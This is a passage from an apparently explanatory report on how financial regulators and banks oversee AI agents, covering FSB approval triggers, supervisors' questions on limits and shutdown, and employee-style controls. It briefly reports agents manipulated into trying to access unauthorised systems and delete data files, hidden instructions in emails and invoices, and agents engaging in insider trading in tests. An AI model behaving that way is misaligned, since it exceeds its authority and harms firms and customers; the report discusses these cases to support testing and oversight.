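| Cyber and ICT security | Tests include emails with hidden instructions |
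| Third-party risk management | The firm can carry on if the model's supplier has a failure |

Under the final version of the FSB's practice on human oversight, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. Reuters described these among the changes in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, published by CNA. The Greek technology site Infocom adds that the right degree of oversight depends on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

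Requiring human approval for only some decisions is sounder than requiring it for all of them, given what is known about approvers who receive too many requests. But the firm has the hard task of choosing what triggers approval, because the practices don't specify an amount or a list of actions. One bank could require approval above $10,000 and another above $10 million, and both could claim to follow the practices.

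The June draft was more specific about money, suggesting that firms consider requiring human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above certain thresholds, keeping audit trails of agents' transactions and restricting direct access to payment systems, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. It also said agents are harder to oversee than other software because they may depart from what the firm intended without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly, Reuters reported in The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

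In a case study in the final report, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The account in DIGIT gives no success rate and doesn't name the models, so it shows that such failures occur in a real firm's tests but not how common they are. The case also supports testing, since the insurer found the weakness before it affected any customer.

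PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that an agent's abilities can change over time, especially when it gets new tools or prompts. For example, a firm may approve a research agent in January that can only read public filings, and an administrator may add a connector to the order system in June. The January risk assessment would not cover that access. Treating every new connector as a new application would prevent this, but it would also slow changes down.

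The practices are voluntary, but Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), written about the June draft, expects them to influence how supervisors work. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, evidently sees the same possibility. In its reply to the consultation, GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to keep the practices principles-based and proportionate to the risk, and objected to turning them or the case studies into prescriptive requirements. Banks would bear the cost of such requirements, so they have an interest in opposing them, but the objection has merit because a fixed approval threshold would suit neither a small broker nor a global bank.

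### What supervisors require and what they ask

Few of the current demands on AI agents come from binding rules written for them. Most come from older rules about trading and supervision, voluntary guidance, or questions that supervisors have asked banks privately.

| Source | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule | Automatic checks before an order reaches the market | Binding on US brokers and dealers with market access |
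| FINRA Rule 3110 | A reasonably designed system of supervision | Binding on US brokers |
| EU and UK rules on algorithmic trading | Ability to cancel unexecuted orders at once | Binding on investment firms that trade by algorithm |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Monitoring agents and restricting what they do | Guidance |
| FSB practices | Governance, risk-based approval, security | Voluntary guidance |
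| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | Limits, approval, tracking and shutdown of agents | Reported questions |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Plans against AI-enabled cyber threats | Supervisory request with a deadline |
| Bank of England | Recovery on independent systems | Reported encouragement |

The reported questions are the closest to the subject of this section. In October 2026, Reuters described them in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The three US regulators are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. They are asking banks of all sizes:

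- what limits apply to agents;
- how banks monitor and approve agents' actions;
- whether banks can track and audit agents' decisions;
- what stops an agent from exceeding its authority;
- whether people remain involved in key decisions;
- how a bank can shut an autonomous system down.

The account rests on unnamed sources, and all three regulators declined to comment. The sources say the regulators are still gathering information and have not told banks what to do. The questions focus on cybersecurity agents, such as those that find and respond to attacks, rather than trading agents. Still, a bank that can't explain how it would shut down a security agent probably can't explain how it would shut down a payments agent either.

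European supervisors have concentrated on recovery. In July the ECB gave banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats, including better backups. A Reuters source said euro zone banks must also map where they and their suppliers use AI, and make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps.

In Britain, supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, which uses systems entirely independent of a bank's main technology. These systems would help keep a service running after a shutdown, but would be very expensive. The UK authorities intend to work with the industry rather than add requirements, according to the same report. The Bank of England declined to comment.

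### Should a bank treat an agent like an employee?

The June draft of the FSB's practices suggested that firms might adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final report dropped this and instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The employee comparison is useful in practice because banks already know how to give each person an identity and a manager, separate the person who enters a payment from the one who releases it, and remove access on the day somebody leaves. Chandrasekhar and colleagues recommend adapting such practices for agents. They also recommend that firms periodically test agents with significant authority, under realistic and hostile conditions, to see whether the agents respect restrictions, wait for approval and resist attempts to widen their powers.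 When an agent exceeds its authority, the firm could restrict its permissions, reconfigure or retrain it, suspend it or retire it.

In its response to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase opposed the label "synthetic employees" but supported much of the practice it describes. The bank suggested giving agents individual identifiers and, depending on the use, recording which person, software or other agent invoked, approved, configured or supervised them. It wanted firms to focus on what they need for attribution, accountability and oversight. BNY's Payment Pete, which has a login and a human manager, would fit this approach whether or not BNY calls it an employee.

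The objection is stronger against controls that work through a person's motives. A trader considering using inside information may fear losing her job or going to prison, but an agent has no career to protect. Warnings about detection reduced insider trading in Onyame and colleagues' tests but did not eliminate it.

A manager who has watched an employee handle 1,000 payments correctly has some reason to raise the employee's payment limit. The same record is a weaker reason to raise an agent's limit if the supplier has since replaced the model, or if the next invoice contains a hidden instruction. Copies of one agent may also all make the same mistake at once. If a company uses 200 copies, they may all misread a new invoice format on the same morning, whereas only a few of 200 clerks would be likely to misread it.

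For AI agents, a bank should keep the employee controls that work through access and records, such as separate identities, dual authorisation and a named person in charge. It shouldn't rely on an annual code of conduct or the threat of dismissal, which work through understanding or fear. Retiring an agent also achieves less than dismissing a trader, because a replacement with the same model, instructions and connectors is likely to make the same trade.
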